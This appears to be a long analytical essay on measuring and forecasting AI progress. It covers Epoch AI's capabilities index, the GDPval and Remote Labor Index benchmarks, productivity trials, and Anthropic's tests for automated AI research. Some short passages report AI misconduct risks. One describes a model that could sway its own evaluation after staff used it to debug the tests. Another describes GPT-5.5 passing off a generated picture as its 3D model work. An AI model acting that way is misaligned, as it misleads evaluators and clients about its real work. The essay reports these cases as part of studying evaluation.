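Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 original units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) over the whole period they studied. This yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend for three years and projected a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the public scale.

To make this number easier to interpret, they related the scores to METR's data:

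time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. The forecast horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 hours, or 17 such weeks, for a score of 4.5. In working time, 1,900 hours is nearly a full-time year. Extrapolating from a four-month doubling time in METR's own data gives year-long tasks at almost the same date, but this isn't independent support, because the formula was fitted to METR's results.

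The forecast has done well so far. The same line passes through about 164 in September 2026, when Astra scored 166. But the conversion is rough, and the forecast still has two years to run.

Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what is causing the progress. Growth in training computation may slow, or AI systems may speed up the research. They also found that the method, if used in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

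### Why the units matter

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky considered this kind of chart and decided not to rely on one. He didn't expect AI to pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-level research, at a pace steady enough to extrapolate. He thought AI might instead match the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, and show little sign of being able to do science until very late. He also saw no way to define a vertical axis for AI capability that experts wouldn't fiercely debate. When a new result came out, one AI researcher he knew would call it huge while another called it minor.

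He preferred to extrapolate underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of AI models. Someone who knows that water has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and that it boils at 212, can predict bubbles before any appear.

The index partly answers him. Its ranking of models broadly matches what users report, and it comes from test results rather than impressions. But to say that progress has doubled in speed, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, we need the distances between models to be meaningful as well as their order.

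Those distances depend on the logistic curve. It implies that, on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Test scores alone don't establish this, because if each benchmark could have its own curve shape, quite different distances between the models would fit the same scores equally well.

Suppose the best model gains exactly 15 points a year, and we replace the index with a new number that doubles every five points:

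| Year | Index | New scale: 2^((index − 130) / 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 |
| 1 | 145 | 8 |
| 2 | 160 | 64 |
| 3 | 175 | 512 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, and if we also rewrite the benchmark curves in the new units, every predicted score stays the same. But the index rises in a straight line, while the new scale gains 7 in the first year and 448 in the third. A different rescaling, the square root of (index − 130), gives 0, 3.9, 5.5 and 6.7 for the same models, so progress appears to slow down.

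The doubling column is plausible. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The steady line on Epoch AI's chart and the steep curve on METR's may therefore show much the same progress on different axes.

#### Whether the 2024 speed-up survives

A smooth rescaling can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, but it can't remove a sudden break. It stretches the scale equally just before and just after the break, so the ratio between the two slopes at that point stays the same. When Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted data not used to fit them, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, which favours a real break over a gradual curve.

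Part of the speed-up may also reflect a change in what the index measures. More than half the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out after March 2024, and many of these test mathematics, coding or long computer tasks, which suit reasoning models. METR's data may have a similar problem, because its shortest tasks come from a separate collection. Progress on tests of reasoning probably sped up in 2024, but the evidence that progress in general capability nearly doubled its pace is much weaker.

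### What survives without natural units

The index's strength is prediction, which doesn't require natural units. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between index scores and METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest. Index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. A model's score on familiar tests therefore helps considerably in predicting how it will do on tasks outside the index.

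Extrapolation doesn't need natural units either. A forecaster who continues the straight line in the table above and one who continues the doubling column make the same forecast. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force progress to look steady. But people design new benchmarks to be just beyond current models, and the line may be steady partly for that reason. If designers began making much harder or much narrower tests, the line could bend for reasons unrelated to AI.

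Time gaps between models stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the models in order. The frontier took about eight months to get from o1's level to GPT-5's, so a company whose new model matches o1 in August 2025 is about eight months behind. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. By contrast, their statement that o1-mini was half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4 depends on the scale.

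METR's time horizons use a natural unit, the hour, but it measures the human work a task requires rather than the ability needed to do it. Doubling a horizon from two hours to four has a plain meaning, and a company that pays people by the hour can work out what it might be worth. But the horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which came out three months later. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. More plausibly, the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so a steady gain in ability produces an exponential rise in the horizon. Although METR's unit is better for questions about work, it is therefore no better for questions about how fast AI is becoming more intelligent.

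### Why no value marks transformative AI

Nobody has measured the index at the arrival of transformative AI, whereas people have measured the temperature of boiling water many times. The scale is fixed by two models, neither of which transformed the economy, and it has no maximum. A forecast of 192 in October 2028 therefore can't be turned into a probability of transformation without an assumption about what a model at 192 could do.

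Epoch AI offers a way to interpret a score by converting it back into expected results on each benchmark. A model with a score of 192 would be expected to get almost 100% on ARC-AGI and about 98% on WeirdML. Such a model would have saturated today's tests, but those tests leave out a lot. A forecaster can instead convert the score into a time horizon, but still has to decide how long a horizon is long enough.

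High scores also don't guarantee competence at ordinary work. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. At least with Hong's setup, the score needed to replace even one small organisation's staff was therefore higher than the best score of November 2026, but we can't tell from this result how much higher.

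The index is therefore weak evidence for ruling transformative AI in. It can't rule transformative AI out either, since a specialised system that automates research might have an unremarkable general score. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

### Testing claims of a plateau or a jump

The index is more useful for checking claims about the recent past. Suppose someone had argued in August 2025 that AI progress had stopped with GPT-5. If they were right, the best score would have stayed near 150. It rose to 154 by November and 166 thirteen months after GPT-5's release, a gain much larger than the uncertainty of a few points in either direction. This refutes the claim without any assumption about units, because it requires only that newer models did better across many tests. The milder claim that progress had slowed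 is harder to refute, since it compares distances on the scale.

A plateau would also show up fairly quickly. The frontier normally rises 14 or 15 points a year, so after six months without a rise it would be about 7 points below trend. Even then, the cause might be a company holding back its best model.

A sudden jump would appear as a model far above the trend. At the recent pace, a model ten points above it would have arrived about eight months early. To test whether their method could detect a lasting acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, which the method usually detected within two or three months. If it catches 90% of real accelerations, an assumed figure, and gives a false alarm 38% of the time, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. It would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to 21%, which justifies little more than further investigation.

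METR has used an index of this kind to look for acceleration inside a company. Its November 2026 study of Anthropic relied on Anthropic's own version, according to Globaia, and METR found a faster trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Anyone who follows only the public index would not notice such a speed-up until the company released the models responsible.

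## Benchmarks made of paid work

A general score like Epoch AI's doesn't show whether anyone would pay for what an AI system produces. In the autumn of 2025, two groups published benchmarks built from work people already do for money. OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released the Remote Labor Index.

### Two samples of work

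For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mainly computer-based work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a client. Each task comes with full instructions and any files it requires.

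Other professionals in the same occupation ranked work by people and by AI models on 220 of the tasks, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons with a person's work that it wins or ties. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's output occasionally included its name.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected complete projects instead. They bought most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240, which had taken people more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, working from photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. An AI's deliverable passes if at least two of three evaluators think it is as good as the freelancer's or better and that a reasonable client would accept it.

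| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, 220 of them in the published results | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphic design |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, a commercial AI agent) |
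| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The February figure comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch press report on the index's leaderboard.

The 2.5% at launch amounts to six projects, and they were cheap ones. Manus completed work worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

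### Why the launch scores were so far apart

The two groups tested some of the same models, so better AI doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5, for example, won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but passed 1.7% of the freelance projects.

The scoring rules don't explain much of the gap either. Both require AI to match a professional, and GDPval may be stricter in one respect, because an expert can reject usable work for being second best. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its deliverables on those tasks as bad or catastrophic, and the rest as acceptable or better than the human version. If GDPval had passed all usable work, GPT-5 would have scored about 80% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.82), widening the gap.

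Length looks like a better explanation, since the freelance projects took people about four times as long. On GDPval, models do worse as tasks get longer. But on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take people only about two hours, Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30% in February 2026, far below GDPval's 74%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as human working time rose. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. (METR's time horizon is therefore a poor fit for remote work in general.)

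The most important difference is probably what the worker has to deliver. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, which language models are good at. The freelance projects tend to require visual or audio work, partly because Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. In their sample of failures, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files, with some overlap. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. Agents often couldn't check and fix such work, and a single bad component is enough for a client to reject an otherwise good project.

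Some of the failures came from the test setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software, and one setup ran on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't work. But after the index's developers installed more software and extended the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the setup accounts for a small part of a gap of 45 percentage points.

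### From six projects to ninety-nine

The best automation rate reached 15.8% in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5, and 41.3% (about 99 of the 240 projects) in November. The Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months. Welingelichte Kringen points out that a percentage can't keep doubling, so it is more sensible to extrapolate the odds of success, which rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would pass 90% of the projects in about September 2027.

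That date depends heavily on one model's score. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 21.3%, and the same calculation with its score gives mid-2028. The last projects may also be much harder than the ones AI has already completed.

Agents also had more resources by July. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a standard budget of $30 per project, but the July limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours of working time, professional software and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. These changes make the July results a better measure of what AI can do, but part of the rise since launch comes from them rather than from better models.

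All-or-nothing scoring may have made progress look more sudden than it was. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and say which was closer to acceptable. Newer models generally did better, even though nearly every project still failed. Mertens and colleagues found broad, continuous improvement on individual text tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps.

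Judging the work becomes harder as it improves. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time at launch, but two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge calibrated on earlier models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of its own 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to catch this. Automated scores can therefore help rank AI models, but they are a poor guide to how much work a client would accept.

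### From a score to saved time

Even if a benchmark score is accurate, several other things have to happen before AI changes the economy. AI has to do as well on a company's own work as it did on the test, and it has to save time even after counting the time people spend checking its results. Companies then have to use the saved time to make more or better products, customers have to want those products, and the gains have to be large relative to the whole economy.

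Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the savings by assuming that a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough.

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

People took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as a person. But it succeeded 39% of the time, so a professional who reviews its attempt and redoes the task if it failed would take about 360 minutes on average, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

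By the same formula, a better model with a 74% success rate would make the work go about 1.8 times as fast if the other values stayed the same. A model that always succeeded would make it only about 3.6 times as fast, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking. Below a success rate of about 28%, using AI takes longer than doing the work unaided. These figures are rough because the formula treats acceptable but second-best work as useless, which understates the savings, and leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

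In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that directly tested whether access to AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by about 20%. The trial measured working time on familiar code, so it doesn't show how AI would do the same tasks alone or how much it would help someone new to the code.

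In February 2026 METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but the programmers' mistaken impression of their own speed is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

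### From more code to more software

Saving time on a task doesn't guarantee more finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Comparing activity with releases tests whether extra work becomes extra products, and downloads indicate demand for them.

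This pattern could have several causes. Developers may write code faster than they can test it and agree on what to release, or AI may encourage them to write code that adds little. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a company can put more improvements into each one. And people have limited time for new software, so downloads might stay flat even if the products got better. The result still shows why a forecaster shouldn't read a 180% rise in activity as a 180% rise in output, and it is consistent with national productivity figures, which show no clear acceleration.

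### Why sound steps may not make a sound chain

It is tempting to take the best study of each step and multiply the results. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this can fail even if every study is right about what it measured. Writing Warr(C) for "the evidence is good enough to justify inference C", he puts the point as follows:

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

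The last term, "combined inference", means taking the first step and then the second. It can fail when the second step doesn't start from the conclusion of the first. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm separately finds that its lawyers produce good memos with an AI research tool. Both studies are about "legal work", but the firm tested a different system on different tasks, with lawyers correcting the output. The firm's result doesn't depend on the benchmark, so the two studies don't form a combined inference.

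Findings about separate steps can also seem to fit together when they can't be combined. Suppose one study shows that a model makes a serious error in 10% of legal memos, and another shows that lawyers catch 80% of such errors. Together, these figures suggest that 2% of memos reach clients with a serious error. But the lawyers in the second study may have been checking an older model, whose errors were easier to spot. If lawyers catch only 30% of the new model's errors, 7% of memos reach clients with one. The 2% estimate would then be wrong even though both studies were correct, because it assumes that the two models make the same kind of errors.

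Reynolds's remedy is to check, at each join, whether the two studies match in what they tested, on which population, under what conditions, with what outcome and in what period. If they don't, the join needs separate evidence. GDPval and METR's first trial fail this check because GDPval's graders judged self-contained deliverables from 44 occupations, while METR timed programmers on code they had maintained for years. So the slowdown in METR's trial doesn't refute GDPval's near-parity, and the near-parity gave no good reason to expect that those programmers would save time.

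Supporters of argument-based validity, an approach from educational testing, could reply that they already require evidence for every assumption in an argument. Reynolds accepts this and presents his audit as a way to find the assumptions that people miss when different organisations produce the evidence. The same objection applies to pessimistic arguments, such as multiplying a low test score by a low adoption rate to show that AI will have little effect, without evidence that the two can be combined this way.

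### What low and high scores can exclude

A low acceptance rate is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace remote workers in general. In October 2025 the best agent failed 97.5% of the freelance projects, and it would still have failed more than 90% with a setup that tripled its score. AI still could not replace remote workers in general in November 2026, when the best agent failed 58.7% of the projects. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which supports the same conclusion for a different kind of work.

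The 2.5% score was little help in predicting the following year's progress, though. Within about 13 months, AI could complete a large share of such projects. Transformative AI also may not need every skill in the sample, such as making an acceptable advertisement for a tree-care company.

A score near 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do all remote work. The sample covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. GDPval leaves out work that depends on private company software or on knowledge that people find hard to write down. Its tasks also come with exact instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required.

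Brand and Burnham expect that saturating these benchmarks would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use AI agents already do. The benchmarks can't show how far that shift would raise output, because that depends partly on demand. If the price of a logo fell from $200 to $5, buyers would save money, but the effect on the economy would be small unless they wanted far more design work or spent the savings on something else that AI also made abundant.

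Adoption may also be slow. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and people are reluctant to be test subjects. He also sees jobs as bundles of tasks, so when AI takes over some tasks, employers redefine the job around the rest. He expects AI to change the economy enormously, but over decades.

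### Transformation without broad success at paid work

Ajeya Cotra replies in the same conversation that AI could have its first drastic effects before it spreads through the economy. She worries that companies might use AI almost exclusively to develop better AI, and turn to other work only when they have a very capable and flexible system. Outsiders would then see little change for a while, then a lot within a few years. Slow adoption by the most cautious hospitals or law firms would delay the point at which AI has taken over every job, but it would not delay the first use of AI that has explosive consequences.

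If she is right, transformative AI could be close even if AI still does poorly at ordinary paid work, so a mediocre score on the Remote Labor Index is only weak evidence against it. But her scenario also requires skills learned in code and simulations to transfer to the messier real world, which the freelance projects partly test. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is some evidence for her view, although nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of it came from training on similar projects.

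Narayanan predicts that AI will affect the rest of the world gradually, whatever happens inside AI companies. He said he would change his mind if there were strong evidence that those companies were letting AI systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant amounts of money. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't provide that evidence, because they measure the quality of finished work and not how much authority anyone has given the system that produced it.

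## Tests developers use to rule out automated AI research

If AI companies come to use AI mainly to build better AI, as Cotra fears, the first signs would appear in their own research departments. Trends in compute costs, algorithmic efficiency and METR's time horizons mostly reflect work done by people, with little help from AI until recently. Once AI systems do most of that work, these trends may no longer predict the pace of progress. Anyone who uses them to rule out transformative AI by some date is therefore assuming that AI won't take over AI research well before then.

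Automated research wouldn't necessarily make progress accelerate, because problems tend to get harder once researchers have solved the easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers take 12 months to halve the computation needed to train a given system. Each halving lets AI do research 40% faster, but the next halving takes 20% more work. The second halving then takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.4, or 10.3 months, the third takes 8.8, and the intervals keep shrinking. If each halving instead takes 60% more work than the last, the second takes 13.7 months, and progress slows down even though AI keeps getting faster at research. AI can therefore help researchers greatly today without causing self-sustaining acceleration.

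### Thresholds and failed tests

Several AI developers have safety policies that commit them to stronger precautions once a model has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tracked three levels of ability in AI research and development (R&D):

- At the checkpoint, a model can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours.
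- At AI R&D-4, it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.
- At AI R&D-5, it can dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up.

Anthropic had already taken the precautions that go with the checkpoint. If a model reaches AI R&D-4, the company must also identify in writing the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it has reduced them.

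Trying a model out as a junior researcher for several months before every release would take too long, so Anthropic tests it on parts of the job. A model that can't do most of them would not meet expectations for an entry-level researcher, so a low score rules out AI R&D-4. A high score means only that the company has to look more closely, because the tasks test abilities that are necessary for the job but may not be sufficient. The tests can therefore rule out AI R&D-4 only while models keep failing them.

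### Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 they had mostly stopped failing. These are the results that Anthropic reported on its research tests for Opus 4.6:

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with experimental software around the model |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Build software that improves a weaker model's results | Score of 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
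| Train a four-legged robot | Score of 12 | About 21 and 22 at best, in two variants |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex checks | 66% |
| Small machine-learning research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated and no longer helped to rule out AI R&D-4. Its summary mentions only the time-series task as an exception, but the model also fell short on the compiler test, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 40 hours. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already passed one threshold by scoring 0.604 on the research projects.

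Anthropic probably couldn't have relied on the two remaining failures. Someone can be a good junior researcher without ever writing a compiler, so failing to write one is weak evidence about the job. The result on low-level code also more than doubled when engineers changed the software around the model, and a similar change might have turned the near misses into passes. Another reason for caution was that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the testing software and analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this had caused a significant problem, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

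#### The survey of sixteen

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of work on tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

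There was a reason to follow up with the respondents whose answers did not favour a rule-out, since several had given inconsistent answers, such as expecting a replacement while doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. But the 11 whose answers favoured a rule-out got no follow-up, and some of them may also have misunderstood the question.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examines the case Anthropic built on this survey, adds that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. A more accurate count is 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one whose view is unclear.

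Even 16 clear answers would have shown little, because "unlikely", meaning below 50%, was the lowest answer available. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR considered this a significant flaw. It also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, given how badly the programmers in its own trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed. It was less worried that the survey's title and wording revealed the aim of ruling the threshold out or in, and that staff were asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

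METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Such a record of use is good evidence, but a company doesn't have it yet when it decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic had better evidence than the survey. It looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Because the threshold requires *full* automation, each of these failures is direct evidence that the model falls short of it. Anthropic gave neither a count nor a list, so outsiders can't tell whether these were a few awkward gaps or a large part of the work.

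Anthropic called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and thought it highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future. It also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, to the standard its policy requires only for models that have reached AI R&D-4. This seems sensible when the test no longer gives a clear answer, because the precaution then doesn't depend on a disputed judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model but thought the process was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

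Opus 4.6 also gives forecasters a rare check on what a pass means. It passed most of a set of tests that Anthropic had designed as early signs of automated research, but it turned out not to automate research. The tests measured abilities that a junior researcher needs, but a model can have most of them and still lack those that staff found missing, such as managing a week of loosely defined work or identifying which results matter to the organisation.

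### Measuring the speed of research instead

Later in 2026, Anthropic based its judgements partly on comparisons between models. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5, released at the end of June, was below the research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a reasonable use of old tests, since a test can still rank two models after both have passed the rule-out score. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the comparison can't show that Sonnet 5 is safe.

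In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The acceleration threshold concerns how fast AI is improving and why, rather than which tasks a model can do, so no model can saturate it. But to apply it, the company has to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

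Even the speed is hard to pin down. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) discusses Anthropic's estimates of its models' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index up to Claude Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April 2026. The estimates depend on when the faster trend began:

| Start of the faster trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
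| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

If "dramatic" meant a doubling, progress would be just below the threshold in the upper row and more than twice the threshold in the lower one. The larger estimate covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it depends almost entirely on one model's score, and I would not treat it as a lasting rate.

A steeper trend also doesn't show that AI did the research, because a larger model or a bigger training budget could raise the index too. METR's November study inside Anthropic tried to separate these causes, but its estimate of a very rough doubling, mostly due to AI, is too uncertain to show whether progress had passed a threshold of that size.

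#### The share of research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude worked at the "collaborates" level or higher on more than 90%, but was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

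Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. Moderate rating errors wouldn't erase a rise this large, but a change in how staff write about their work might account for some of it.

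The share of work that AI leads is not a measure of speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the part of the original working time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the speed this way, AI would have to lead half of the work. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller if staff give Claude experiments they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

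When AI automates part of the research process, the slowest remaining step soon limits progress. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is some evidence against sudden, runaway self-improvement, though companies have a strong incentive to automate review next.

Even with bottlenecks, progress could be very fast without full automation. METR objected that Anthropic had ruled out only the complete replacement of a researcher. Progress might still accelerate enormously if AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people kept choosing the direction. If those tasks take up 90% of research time and AI does them 20 times faster, then by Amdahl's law research goes almost seven times as fast. A model could therefore fail the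 AI R&D-4 standard because it lacks a junior researcher's sense of priorities, and still speed up progress far beyond forecasts based on past trends.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three possible futures that Anthropic describes. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI keeps making research more efficient while people direct it, so that a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI fully takes over its own improvement. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is a fairly weak reason, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time.

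### Running out of benchmarks

The difficulty with Opus 4.6 extends beyond one company's tests. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, a task close to the start of a research job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the test 15 months later. It also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that outsiders need evidence from inside the companies to judge this.

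In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, extended METR's difficulty with its time horizon to every benchmark. The researcher thought it likely that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. The researcher argued that tasks the best models fail are becoming more expensive to make, and take so long to make that models may master them before the benchmark is finished.

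The prediction is only about upper limits. An old benchmark could still rank models or show that a small model is weak. The prediction also allows that benchmarks made in 2027 could set upper limits, if anyone can make them quickly enough.

In biology, a trial with people still put an upper limit on a model's abilities after a set of automated tasks had stopped doing so. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the rule-out scores on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. But when Anthropic had experts use the model to plan a difficult virology procedure, their plans contained an average of 6.6 critical errors. Anthropic would have stopped treating the result as a rule-out only if the average had been below 1.8.

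#### Harder tests

The METR researcher estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The timing would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which would cost $480,000 at the $150 an hour METR assumed in its speedrun study, so the estimate presumably allows for more expensive specialists or failed attempts. Either amount is small for a company that spends billions on computing, but large for a university group.

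Epoch AI's Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski were less pessimistic in a conversation for the organization. Adamczewski argued that the value of knowing what AI can do rises with the cost of finding out. He guessed, without much confidence, that AI already makes him about twice as fast at building benchmarks. Burnham suggested releasing a few sample tasks early, so that a team can change course if models solve them. He also said that people learn something even from a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release.

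That last point is true, but such a benchmark can't rule anything out. One example is Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR. A model gets the documentation of an existing program and can run the program but not see its code. It then has to write a new program that behaves identically. The designers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program, up to some of the biggest ever written. Before the release, models had solved many of the early tasks, including one that Adamczewski guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. The hardest tasks, with around 100,000 lines of code, were still unsolved, but he thought models might manage those too if they could work for longer.

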